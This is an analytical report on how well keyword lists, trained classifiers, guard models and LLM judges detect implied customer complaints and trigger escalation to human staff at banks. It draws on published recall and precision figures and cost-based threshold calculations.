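Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*, tested a keyword list on live messages at Cerebral, an American online mental health care company. The list had 275 words and phrases, some as general as "feel terrible", for finding messages that suggested suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. It matched 9,795 of the 102,471 messages patients sent in October 2022. The reported recall was 99.3%, and precision was just under 6%.

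The true recall was probably lower. The paper's text mentions four crisis messages that the list missed, with phrases like "tired of being alive" and "not exist", but one of its tables shows 28, which would make recall 95%. Both counts depend on staff noticing a missed crisis later and recording it in a spreadsheet. Swaminathan and colleagues expected these records to be good because Cerebral's policy required staff to pass every crisis to specialists, and they assumed that the other unmatched messages, more than 92,000 of them, were all harmless. If one in 500 of those was a crisis, recall was only 74%.

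The list also flagged about 17 harmless messages for every crisis. Checking them at five minutes each would have taken about 770 hours that month. Cerebral avoided this by passing the matches to a trained classifier, which discarded most of the false alarms before staff saw them.

Bloom and colleagues counted misses more reliably, because people read every message in their test, whether or not it matched. Two trained coders labelled each of 171,468 pieces of text from 22 teenagers, many of them at high risk of suicide, and a third settled disagreements. They found 749 that were related to suicide. The list tailored to teenagers, which included slang such as "kms" (kill myself) and "sewer slide", had 86% recall and 57% precision. The suicide-related part of Swaminathan's list, which came from patients at Cerebral, did worse overall on the same text, so a bank that buys a ready-made complaints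 list should test it on its own customers' messages. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, matched the tailored list's recall but had only 36% precision, though that is a poor guide to current LLM judges.

Even the 86% excludes many of the hardest cases, where the meaning comes entirely from earlier messages. The coders used surrounding messages to settle ambiguities, but counted a message only if it contained some plausible reference to suicide itself. Under the reasonable-recipient test in *Davis*, reviewers of a bank's chats would have to count these implied cases, so a keyword list's recall would probably be lower.

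Whether the list is precise enough depends on the condition it is meant to detect. Bloom and colleagues counted jokes such as "missed the bus kms" as related to suicide. In a larger set of messages the list had flagged, they estimated that only 14.5% of the suicide-related ones expressed the writer's own genuine and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A trigger for "this person is thinking of suicide now" would therefore raise far more false alarms than one would expect from the 57%.

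Complaints may be harder to detect with a keyword list than suicidal language. People rarely type "kms" when asking about a bank statement, but words like "fee", "again" and "still" are common in ordinary questions. A list of angry words would also miss many of the complaints Jin and Aletras found that contain no explicit reproach.

### Keyword routing at a British firm

Keyword triggers are still used in British finance, with some encouragement from the regulator. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review of how firms check whether customers get good results, describes one firm that added in-app chat and then an AI chatbot to send customers to the right team. The chatbot used keyword recognition to spot signs that a customer might be vulnerable, and escalated those cases for priority handling. The FCA lists this under good practice. Over six months, the firm's average first response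 time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours.

Those improvements are impressive, but they are averages for customer support and don't measure recall. A chatbot that answers everyone quickly will have a fast first response time even if it misses half the vulnerable customers. The FCA gives no figure for missed cases. Elsewhere in the same review, it criticises firms that treat measures of activity as a proxy for good outcomes, and that criticism could apply here.

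Money and Mental Health, a British charity that assesses firms' services, tested a bank's chatbot with a mystery shopper who wrote about struggling with mental health and spending, and disclosed a mental health problem. The chatbot passed the shopper to a member of staff within about a minute. Stevens (2026), who works for the charity, suggests in *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* that the "AI" in this example is probably keyword recognition or another routing technique that contact centres have used for over a decade.

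This was a good result for the shopper, but a keyword list containing "mental health" would have achieved it too. A harder test would be a customer who writes, "I keep ordering things at 3am and I can't look at the statement."

### What keyword triggers are good for

Keywords work best when the condition largely determines the wording. Blair expected much better recall from searches for names and dates in newspapers, since an article about IBM will almost certainly contain "IBM". A bank can use a keyword list to catch "ombudsman", "subject access request" or the format of a regulator's case numbers. The list will still miss people who don't use those terms, and the law does not require them to.

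Keywords also suit drug names. *Medication-related suicide plans in children and adolescents* searched conversations from a crisis text service for names in a US government drug directory, using fuzzy matching to allow for small differences in spelling. Standard phrases suit keywords too. *Please Reach Out* (2026) checked whether AI systems' replies referred people to professional help or a helpline. Keyword patterns agreed closely with 336 human labels, though an LLM judge agreed even more closely.

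A keyword trigger always gives the same verdict for the same message, so the bank can run a proposed change on last month's chats and see exactly which verdicts would change. Bloom and colleagues also note that keyword lists are fast, cheap and better for privacy than LLMs.

A keyword list's misses matter more when the bank uses the list to filter messages before a classifier. At Cerebral, the classifier ran only on messages that matched the list, so it could not catch any that the list missed. A bank can instead run the list alongside a classifier or LLM judge and escalate a message if either one flags it. The list may then add some false alarms, but it cannot stop the other trigger from catching a complaint.

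## How well do trained classifiers catch what is implied?

A keyword list can only catch a complaint that contains a telltale phrase, and "Third month in a row. Two of your people told me it was sorted" has none. A classifier can combine several weak clues.

The simplest kind of trained classifier works on single words. It starts from a fixed value, adds a weight for each word in the message, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the starting value is −3 and the weights are +0.8 for "month", +0.9 for "row", +1.2 for "told" and −0.4 for "sorted". A message with those four words totals −0.5 and scores 0.38. If "thanks" has a weight of −1.5, "All sorted now, thanks" scores 0.007. Software adjusts the weights until messages that people have labelled as complaints tend to score high and the rest low.

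Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras (2019), in *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media*, trained classifiers to detect complaints on Twitter. They took 1,971 tweets to which a company's support account had replied, labelled 1,232 of them as complaints, and added 1,478 random tweets as non-complaints. The most typical features of complaints included question marks and the words "not", "my", "still", "why" and "charged". Angry words mattered less. The best ready-made sentiment or emotion model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for answering "not a complaint" every time. A classifier trained on word counts reached 80%.

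Later classifiers start from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned to fill in hidden words in large amounts of text. Its representation of "sorted" depends on the words around it, so the final layer, which produces the score, receives different input for "told me it was sorted" than for "all sorted now".

### Setting the threshold

Let C_false be the cost of escalating a conversation that contains no complaint, and C_miss the extra cost of leaving a complaint with the assistant. If the probability of a complaint is *p*, the expected cost of escalating is (1 − *p*) × C_false and the expected cost of staying silent is *p* × C_miss. Escalating is cheaper when

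*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the bank decides that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Among conversations scoring exactly at that threshold, staff would read 50 ordinary ones to find one complaint, which is the trade-off the bank accepted. A threshold of 0.5, a common default in software, is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

The rule can favor sending every conversation to a human. If 7,000 of the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations are complaints, leaving them all with the assistant does as much harm as 350,000 false alarms, while sending every conversation to a human causes only 93,000. A bank that gets this result should check whether a miss is really 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and whether it still is once the queue for staff is hours long. If so, the assistant shouldn't handle these conversations without a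 good trigger.

### When a score of 0.02 does not mean 2%

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is well calibrated if about 2% of the conversations it scores at 0.02 are complaints, and likewise for every other score.

A common cause of bad calibration is a training set with too many complaints. In the Twitter data, 36% of the tweets were complaints, or odds of about 0.56 to 1. If 1% of the bank's conversations are complaints, the odds are about 0.01 to 1, or 55 times lower. A classifier trained on the Twitter mix would therefore give scores whose odds are 55 times too high, even if complaints and ordinary messages looked the same in both places. A score of 0.5 would mean a 1.8% probability of a complaint, and the right cut-off for the 50-to-1 bank would be 0.52. If the bank applied its 2% threshold to the raw scores, it would escalate conversations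 with as little as a 1-in-2,700 chance of being a complaint.

That error wastes staff time, but it is easy to correct once the bank knows its base rate. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. Suppose the classifier gives 10,000 conversations a score of 0.01, but 4% of them are complaints. The trigger doesn't fire on any of them, so it misses 400 complaints. If one missed complaint is as harmful as 50 false alarms, those misses are as harmful as 20,000 false alarms, whereas escalating every conversation would have produced 9,600.

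To check calibration, the bank can group conversations by score and have people label a random sample from each group. They have to read many low-scoring conversations, because the decision threshold is in that range. If the true rate of complaints in a group is 2%, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 11 and 29.

Good calibration does not guarantee good recall. A classifier that gave every conversation a score equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which conversations to escalate.

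### Complaint detection since 2019

Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). F1 treats the two symmetrically, so it cannot show which one is low. For example, one classifier might catch 950 of 1,000 complaints and raise 407 false alarms, for 95% recall and 70% precision. Another might catch 700 and raise 37 false alarms, for 70% recall and 95% precision. Both have an F1 of 81%. If a missed complaint counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the first classifier's weighted error total is 2,907 and the second's is 15,037.

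Papers on complaints often use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for complaints and non-complaints. On the Twitter data, Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues reached 79. Jin and Aletras reached 87 with BERT in *Complaint Identification in Social Media with Transformer Networks* (2020), and a year later they reached 88.2 by training one model to both detect complaints and grade their severity.

The 2020 paper also reports that BERT missed 15.2% of complaints and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the other tweets. Those rates imply an F1 of about 83 for complaints and 91 for non-complaints, so the average of 87 overstates how well BERT detects complaints, which is what the trigger is for. The table applies the same error rates to a month at the bank with a 1% base rate.

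| | Twitter data | Bank's month |
|---|---|---|
| All messages or conversations | 3,449 | 100,000 |
| Complaints | 1,232 | 1,000 |
| Complaints caught | about 1,044 | 848 |
| False alarms | about 227 | about 10,150 |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 82% | 8% |
| F1 for complaints | 83 | 14 |

The lower base rate reduces precision. At 50 to 1 the classifier would still be worth running, since its errors would total about 17,750 units, compared with 50,000 without a trigger.

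Jin and Aletras examined 50 of the complaints that BERT missed and attributed 26% of the misses to implicit expression and 14% to irony. In one of the ironic tweets, a customer thanked a company for a box that "shreds apart even when carried by both handles". Fang, Zong and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Intensity of Complaints on Social Media*, did a similar analysis with models that rated the strength of complaints from −1 to 1. They used 3,103 posts about education from Weibo, a Chinese platform, and counted predictions off by more than 0.5 as errors. Of 100 errors, they attributed 43% to irony, 29% to implicit expression and 28% to vague or incomplete wording. Some of those errors would not matter to a trigger, because it can still fire on a complaint whose strength it has underestimated.

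These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a classifier misses implied complaints. BERT may have missed quite a low share of them. Jin and Aletras later counted about 35% of the complaints in the Twitter data as containing no explicit reproach. If those produced 26% of the misses, BERT missed roughly 11% of them, compared with 15% overall. Fifty errors are too few to rely on, and the two papers may have defined "implicit" differently, but these figures give no sign that implied complaints were especially hard to detect.

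The way the data was collected may explain this. Two thirds of the non-complaints were random tweets. Words about family, pets and God were typical of non-complaints, while words about orders, deliveries and passwords were typical of complaints. A classifier could therefore recognise many implied complaints by their subject. Subject is little help in a bank's chat, where nearly everyone is writing about the bank. It is harder to tell an implied complaint from a plain question, and 22% of the 50 false alarms that Jin and Aletras examined were questions, including one about the cost of a text message to a US number.

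A change of industry also affects performance. When Jin and Aletras trained BERT on eight sectors and tested it on a ninth, macro F1 ranged from 77.5 to 88.2. The nine sectors did not include banking.

Language models have since raised the score on these tweets a little. *Instruction Tuning Vs. In-Context Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six small open models, and the best, Qwen2-7B, reached a macro F1 of 90 with 32 examples of each class in its prompt. There may be little room for improvement on this dataset, because the two people who labelled the original 1,971 tweets agreed on only about 87% of them before discussing the rest, judging by their kappa of 0.73. On sarcasm, the same six models averaged 57% accuracy, when always answering "not sarcastic" would have scored 78%.

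Results on Vietnamese shopping reviews are similar. *Vietnamese Complaint Detection on E-Commerce Websites* (2021) reports an F1 of 92 for a trained classifier, and *Detecting complaints on e-commerce websites using large language models* reports averages above 90 in most cases without complex fine-tuning. In *Think Before You Classify*, Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025) tested how well 14 language models sorted financial complaints already filed with the CFPB into five product types. Because every text was a complaint, the test did not measure how often the models fail to recognize one.

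### Measuring how implied a sentence is

Sorting sentences into "explicit" and "implied" loses a lot of detail. *ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a scale, defining implicitness as the distance between a sentence's literal meaning and what the speaker means by it. "You are talking too loudly" has a small distance, while "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate", said to a noisy neighbour, has a large one.

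ImpScore calculates the distance in four steps:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Two learned matrices each reduce this to 64 numbers, one list for the literal meaning and one for the intended meaning.
3. A third matrix converts the second list so that the two are comparable.
4. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it runs from 0 (they point the same way) to 2 (they point in opposite directions).

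Wang and colleagues trained the matrices on 56,290 pairs of implicit and explicit sentences with similar meanings, and as many pairs with different meanings. Training pushed the implicit sentence's score at least 0.5 above the explicit one's. On pairs held back for testing, ImpScore scored the implicit sentence higher 95% of the time. It also ranked new sentences about as well as the ten participants in a small study.

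They then divided hateful messages from existing datasets into eight bands by implicitness score, asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B whether each message was problematic, and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the same messages. Since every message was hateful, accuracy here is the same as recall. In two of the datasets, accuracy fell steadily for all three systems as implicitness rose, and was very low in the top bands. It also fell in a third, except that both language models improved in the highest band, where many messages were nearly identical.

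This is better evidence than the error analyses because it gives recall at each level of implicitness. Some of the drop could come from wrong labels, though, since people are more likely to disagree about whether a veiled remark is hateful. ImpScore also scores one sentence at a time, so its score for "And the one in September?" cannot reflect that the question is part of a grievance about fees.

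### Do newer models do better?

All three systems are old, and much of the later work on implied hate and distress does not settle whether current models have the same weakness. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes implied hate as far harder to detect than explicit hate, but cites studies from 2021 and 2023 as evidence. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) covers remarks such as the claim that a quickly promoted woman must know how to "communicate" with male bosses, but the models it tested include older ones such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that language models responded properly to explicit posts about suicide but often missed indirect and metaphorical ones. This is worrying for any bank whose customers write about debt, though the models date from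 early 2025 at the latest.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested more recent models on a different kind of implied meaning, in which a request conflicts with something the user said earlier. In the paper's example, a user plans a trip for a wife and children and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Each model had to decide whether the latest message fitted the earlier ones, openly revised them, or implicitly conflicted with them. The test contained 127 of these implicit conflicts.

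| Model | Recall on implied conflicts | Macro F1, all three classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55% | 72 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13% | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training on the task | 84% | 81 |

The three large models frequently mistook implied conflicts for normal conversation. None of them is its maker's newest model. A conflict between two requests is also different from a complaint, but detecting an implied case of either requires noticing something the user never states. The last two rows, which matter most for a bank, show that a small model went from nearly the worst to the best after training on 2,487 synthetic examples, 917 of them implied conflicts. Its macro F1 also rose, so it did not gain recall just by calling everything a conflict.

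Training also helped in *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews* (2026), where a trained classifier detected suggestions in reviews with 92% recall, compared with 68% for a prompted Gemma-3 and 30% for hand-written rules. The task was to find explicit suggestions, so this is weaker evidence about implied ones.

Dissatisfaction with an AI assistant is harder to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Models had to tell from a user's next message whether the previous reply was one of these, which was true for 17.8% of the messages. They were scored on roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, scored 25.9%.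 A small version of BERT, trained on about 500 messages, scored 33.1%.

Those scores are poor, but many of the messages may contain no dissatisfaction. A user who silently dislikes an answer and moves on has not complained under the British definition. Other messages only make sense alongside the user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, got a flowery one, and typed "SHORTER". When Saito and colleagues included the previous message, the score of a method that looked for messages unlike the rest rose from 20.0% to 32.8%, but the trained BERT's score barely changed.

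### The complaints that nobody labelled

A bank that trains its own classifier will probably start with conversations that staff logged as complaints. Staff are more likely to log obvious complaints, so the log contains too few implied ones. The implied complaints that staff missed will also be labeled as non-complaints in the training data.

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 conversations are complaints, 600 explicit and 400 implied, and staff logged 90% of the explicit ones but only 30% of the implied ones. The training data then has the right label for 540 explicit complaints and 120 implied ones, while the other 280 implied complaints are labeled as non-complaints. Suppose also that the implied complaints look much like 7,600 ordinary questions about fees, so the classifier gives all 8,000 conversations the same score. The true probability of a complaint in this group is 400/8,000,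 or 5%, but the classifier will learn 120/8,000, or 1.5%. With a threshold of 2%, the bank should escalate the whole group, but the trigger will escalate none of it.

Testing against the log won't reveal the problem. The classifier will look well calibrated, because 1.5% of the group does have a complaint label. If it catches every explicit complaint, its recall against the log will be 540/660, or 82%, while its true recall is 60%. If staff had overlooked explicit and implied complaints at the same rate, the bank could scale up all the scores. Because the rates differ, someone has to read conversations that staff didn't log.

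Research datasets have similar gaps. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues started from tweets that a support account had answered, which leaves out any complaint that the company ignored. They also gathered 18,218 tweets by searching for hashtags such as #badservice, which state the complaint openly. Simply adding these tweets to the training data lowered macro F1 by more than two points, though a method that treated them as a separate source raised it by one. Fang and colleagues chose their Weibo topics with keywords such as "unfair". When Wang and colleagues ran ImpScore on six hate speech datasets, one that other researchers had collected with a word list scored very low on implicitness.

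The bank can write the missing examples itself or have a language model generate them, as Wang, Zhu and Ning did, but the labels need careful checking. When Wang, Zhu and Ning checked only the finished messages, and not whether the underlying requirements conflicted, recall on implied conflicts fell from 84% to 24%. Generated examples may also be too obvious. ToxiGen, a large set of hateful messages that a language model wrote to be implicit, also scored low on ImpScore. A reviewer should therefore confirm that each generated message implies a complaint without stating it outright.

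## How well do LLM judges apply a condition written in plain language?

To train a classifier, the bank needs labelled conversations, but its complaints log mislabels many implied complaints. An LLM judge needs no labelled conversations, only a written condition such as "The customer expresses dissatisfaction with the bank's service, in any words and whether or not they are right." Software gives the language model the condition and the transcript, asks for a yes or no answer, and escalates the conversation if the answer is yes.

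The bank can also have the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, which is slower and costs more. Many judges return only a yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust, but others return a probability. In *AdaGuard* (2026), Feng, Ding and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each rule. They treated a rule as broken at 50% or above, far above the 2% threshold that suits the bank's 50-to-1 ratio.

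The judge can be the assistant itself, a separate general-purpose model, or a guard model, which is a smaller model trained to check conversations against rules.

### A public test on support dialogues

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) contains the closest public test of an LLM judge as an escalation trigger. Mazza and Levi both work for Plurai, an AI vendor, and wrote some of the test material themselves. Their Escalation task has 371 customer-support dialogues. Escalation is due when the customer raises the same unresolved need at least three times, in the same or different words. "That didn't work" counts as raising it again, but a message that adds a new constraint, question or piece of information does not.

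The model has to say whether the support agent escalated exactly when it was due. The 286 dialogues that Mazza and Levi kept for testing divide almost evenly:

| | Agent escalated | Agent did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation was due | 74 (correct) | 69 (wrong) |
| Escalation was not due | 70 (wrong) | 73 (correct) |

A model that always answered "correct" would therefore score 51%. The next table shows the accuracy of several models when they applied the whole rule in one step, and when software divided the work into smaller steps. The two divided versions are Mazza and Levi's own program and AFlow, an existing method that automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls.

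| Model | Whole rule in one prompt | Same, after automatic rewriting of the prompt | Mazza and Levi's program | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 56% | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 66% | 65% | 89% | 92% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 69% | 86% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72% | – | 91% | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | – | 72% | – |
| gemini-3.1-pro, with reasoning | 78% | – | – | – |
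| gpt-5.5, with high reasoning | 89% | – | – | – |

A cheap model that answers immediately is close to useless on this task. Mazza and Levi turned reasoning off for the first five models and left it on for the last two, which explains some of the cheap model's disadvantage. AFlow could get around that restriction by writing prompts that asked for intermediate reasoning, which may be why it beat their program with the two weakest models. With 286 dialogues, a score near 90% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the difference between DeepSeek's 91% and gpt-5.5's 89% could be due to chance. Neither gpt-5.5 nor gemini-3.1-pro is its maker's newest model.

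None of these scores measures recall. gpt-5.5's 89% accuracy could come from misses, false alarms or any mix of the two. If it never misread whether the agent had escalated, all of its errors, about 31, were about whether escalation was due. If all were misses, it caught 78% of the 143 dialogues where escalation was due. If all were false alarms, it caught all 143 but also flagged 22% of the rest. In a bank's month with a 1% base rate, that false-alarm rate would produce more than 21,000 false alarms.

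### Breaking the condition into smaller questions

Mazza and Levi's method turns a written rule into a short program. The program asks a language model narrow questions, mostly with yes-or-no answers, and ordinary code decides which text each question applies to and how to combine the answers. One version that the method produced for the Escalation task works like this:

1. The code gives the model the whole conversation and asks whether the customer raised the same unresolved need at least three times.
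2. The code cuts out the agent's last reply and asks whether it connects the customer with a human.
3. The code returns "correct" if both answers are yes or both are no, and "wrong" otherwise.

The second question is easier because the model sees only one reply. The first comes with detailed guidance. For example, rejecting a suggested fix counts as raising the need again, and the model is told to ignore the customer's claim about how many times they have asked. A live trigger would need only the first question, since it has to decide before the agent replies.

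The published score combines both questions, so it is an imperfect measure of how well a model answers the first. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its final verdict is right 82% of the time, because both answers are right 81% of the time and both are wrong, so that the errors cancel out, 1% of the time.

To find such a program, the method starts with the whole rule as a single question and runs it on the labelled examples. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, determines whether a question or the code caused each failure and revises it. It also writes new dialogues to expose mistakes, keeping only those for which a second reading of the full rule gives the intended label. The cycle repeats up to eight times.

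In one of the invented dialogues, the correct verdict depends on a single clause of the rule. A customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived, and the agent suggests checking the tracking page. The customer replies that someone signed for the parcel three days ago, but that they never received it and still want a refund. The agent suggests asking the neighbours, and the customer says nobody has it and asks for the refund again. The program counted three requests and concluded that the agent should have escalated. That was wrong under the written rule, which didn't count the second request because it contained new information that turned a late parcel into a disputed delivery.

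Many support managers would prefer the program's decision, because the customer has asked for the same refund in three consecutive messages without any progress. A judge that applied this rule perfectly would leave the customer with the assistant, and the test would count that as a success. A bank should review the cases its judge decides "correctly" as well as the errors, because some will show that the condition itself needs changing.

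The invented dialogues made almost no difference to the Escalation score, which was 81.6% without them and 81.5% with them, but they added about four to six points on Mazza and Levi's three other tasks. The paper's evidence that programs give steadier verdicts comes from one of those other tasks, in which a model chooses the parts of a financial dashboard that a message refers to. Over five identical runs, 5–7% of the program's answers changed at least once, compared with 37% for gpt-5.5 and 26% for gemini-3.1-pro. Each answer can involve several choices, so these figures probably overstate how often a single yes or no would change.

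The program's clearest advantage is cost. Mazza and Levi calculated that, at list prices, an inexpensive model running the Escalation program would cost about one forty-sixth as much as gemini-3.1-pro applying the whole rule. But a program that suits one model may not help another. When DeepSeek and Gemma ran a program built for gpt-5.4-nano, DeepSeek gained 19 points and Gemma gained one.

A bank could split its complaint condition in the same way, using the British definition, and ask the model whether the customer expresses dissatisfaction, whether it is about a financial service, and whether the customer alleges loss, distress or inconvenience. Staff could then see which answer blocked an escalation. But if the model recognises each element in 95% of true cases, independently of the others, a program that requires all three will catch only 86% of complaints. The lawyers searching STAIRS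 lost documents for the same reason when they required several words at once. Requiring only the first two elements raises recall to 90% and fits the looser definition that a trigger should use anyway.

### Guard models that accept custom rules

Most early guard models sorted messages into fixed categories of harm, such as violence or hate, so a bank could not use them to find complaints. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), from the University of Maryland and the American bank Capital One, trained small models to accept whatever rules the user writes. Each model receives a list of rules and a dialogue, and returns "pass" or "fail", with reasoning if the user wants it. A company can run the model on its own computers, so it does not have to send customers' messages to an outside provider.

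Language models wrote the training dialogues to fit tens of thousands of different rule lists. GPT-4o then checked each dialogue against one rule at a time, because Hoover and colleagues found that general models judge rules best individually. A dialogue failed if it broke any rule on its list. The guard model had to reach the same pass or fail result from the whole list at once.

Some of the rules are escalation triggers. One requires the assistant to connect a user to a customer service agent once they have said "representative" four times, but not before. Another requires it to call the sales team if a customer's budget is over $90,000. Many others, such as a ban on discounts, are unrelated to escalation, so the overall scores measure rule-checking in general.

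Feng and colleagues later ran several models on DynaBench, the DynaGuard test set of 543 dialogues. About half the dialogues broke a rule.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 89% |
| AdaGuard-8B (Feng and colleagues' own guard) | 75% | 77% |
| Jev | 72% | 93% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (fixed categories) | 2% | 100% |

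The guard with fixed categories missed nearly all the violations, even with the rules in its prompt, and the others missed between a fifth and a third. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 25 of the 276 dialogues that broke no rule, or 9%. At these error rates, a bank with 1,000 complaints in 100,000 conversations would correctly flag about 750 of them and get about 9,000 false alarms. A real trigger would probably raise fewer false alarms, because the typical test dialogue was checked against ten rules, any of which could cause one.

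Each guard scored higher than the other on the test its own makers had written. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B reached 80% accuracy and AdaGuard-8B 77%. On Feng and colleagues' test, which covers assistants that use software tools, AdaGuard-8B reached 90% and DynaGuard-8B 64%. A bank choosing between them would learn more from testing both on a few hundred of its own conversations than from either result.

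There is also some doubt about whether these guards apply the rules they receive. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of these cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36%. It seems to have learned what a violation usually looks like, and often to have flagged such content whether or not the list prohibited it. Shuffling the rules also lowered its accuracy from 82% to 74%. *LPG* presents a competing guard, but the deletion test is simple enough for any bank to repeat.

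LLM judges also have trouble with restrictions that go beyond the usual safety categories. *SingGuard* (2026) introduces a guard for text and images. The guard's best version correctly flagged 76% of cases that both the supplied rules and the usual categories prohibit, but its accuracy was 57% when the supplied rules prohibited something the usual categories allow. A bank's complaint condition resembles the second case, since a politely worded complaint about a £12 fee is harmless by ordinary safety standards.

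These results weaken the main advantage of a written condition, which is that the bank can change the trigger by editing a sentence. If the bank adds an exception so that complaints about its adverts no longer escalate, it should run the old and new wording on the same past conversations, including many complaints about adverts, and check that the verdicts change where they should and nowhere else.

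### Evidence spread over several messages

A judge that sees the whole transcript has all the evidence for a grievance like the one in the three short messages about the £12 fee. It still has to connect those messages, and most of the transcript may be about something else.

Conversation length alone may not be the main difficulty. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a test in which models received a constraint at the start of a dialogue and, after several distracting turns, a request that tested whether they still followed it. They followed it 91% of the time at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12. However, the test involved following a single instruction given in one place, which is a different problem from finding a grievance that a customer never states in any one message.

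People and models also disagree about which messages matter. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of how strongly each turn indicated the coming failure in dialogues and longer agent tasks that ended in failure. Across five datasets, the correlation between an annotator's ratings and the average of three LLM judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. A bank that uses an LLM to find the message where a complaint began should therefore expect its measurements of delay to be rough.

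Counting adds a second difficulty, because the model must keep a running total as well as decide whether each message repeats an earlier need. The program above left the count to the model. A bank could instead ask the model after each customer message whether that message repeats an unresolved request without adding anything new, and count the yes answers in code.

Suppose the model recognises 90% of repetitions and its errors are independent. A customer who raises a need for the third time has repeated it twice. The code reaches the threshold only if the model recognised both repetitions, which happens 81% of the time. If the customer raises the need a fourth time, recognising at least two of the three repetitions is enough, and the chance rises to 97%. So for customers who keep trying, most misses only delay the escalation.

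Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a commercial customer-service system in which a language model reads each message and signals when the customer may need a person. Code counts the requests for a human and the clarifying questions already asked, and fixed rules determine from those counts whether to hand over. Wu and colleagues call a handoff a "state-qualified outcome rather than a single-turn keyword decision". The code also limits how often the assistant can ask for clarification, so a customer can't get stuck answering questions indefinitely.

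The design resets the system's accumulated state when the customer changes the subject, to keep details of one problem from affecting another. As a result, a customer who asks for a person about a fee, then about a blocked card, and then about the fee again may never reach the threshold. A separate counter for the whole conversation would avoid this. A bank that promises a human to anyone who asks should transfer the customer at the first request instead of counting requests.

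Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of the system's live conversations to be accurate, compared with 79.0% for the system it replaced. But Wu and colleagues had not yet fully labelled the assistant's actions, so the figure can't be broken down into correct handoffs, misses and false alarms.

### Rules with exceptions

The blender case depended on an exception, and real conditions accumulate exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safety moderation, using 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot that averaged about 13 turns. Each model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. In the easiest version, the rules were independent and there were 16 on average. A harder version added exceptions and rules that applied only under certain conditions, which raised the average to 29.

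The table shows the share of conversations where the model's list was exactly right, first when it read the whole policy and then when it judged one rule at a time. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is an open guard model from OpenAI that accepts custom policies.

| Model and type of rules | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, independent rules | 54% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, with exceptions and conditions | 35% | 52% |
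| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, independent rules | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, with exceptions and conditions | 2% | 42% |

The scores are low partly because a single error counts as failure on the whole list. If errors are independent, a score of 54% on 16 rules means that GPT-5.5 judged each rule correctly about 96% of the time. At that rate, it would get all 29 rules right 33% of the time, close to the observed 35%, so the longer list could by itself account for its drop. List length doesn't fully explain the drop for the guard model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which scored 2% on the longer lists when the same calculation predicts 18%.

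The guard recovered when it judged one rule at a time, because Zhang and colleagues then supplied each rule together with the parts of the policy that affected it. GPT-5.5 also handled exceptions better this way, but did slightly worse on independent rules. The guard's average on a more lenient score, across all versions of the test, rose from 24 to 52, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 54 to 55.5. A bank with separate conditions for complaints, regulators and requests for a human could sensibly use one prompt per condition, with that condition's exceptions written directly beneath it.

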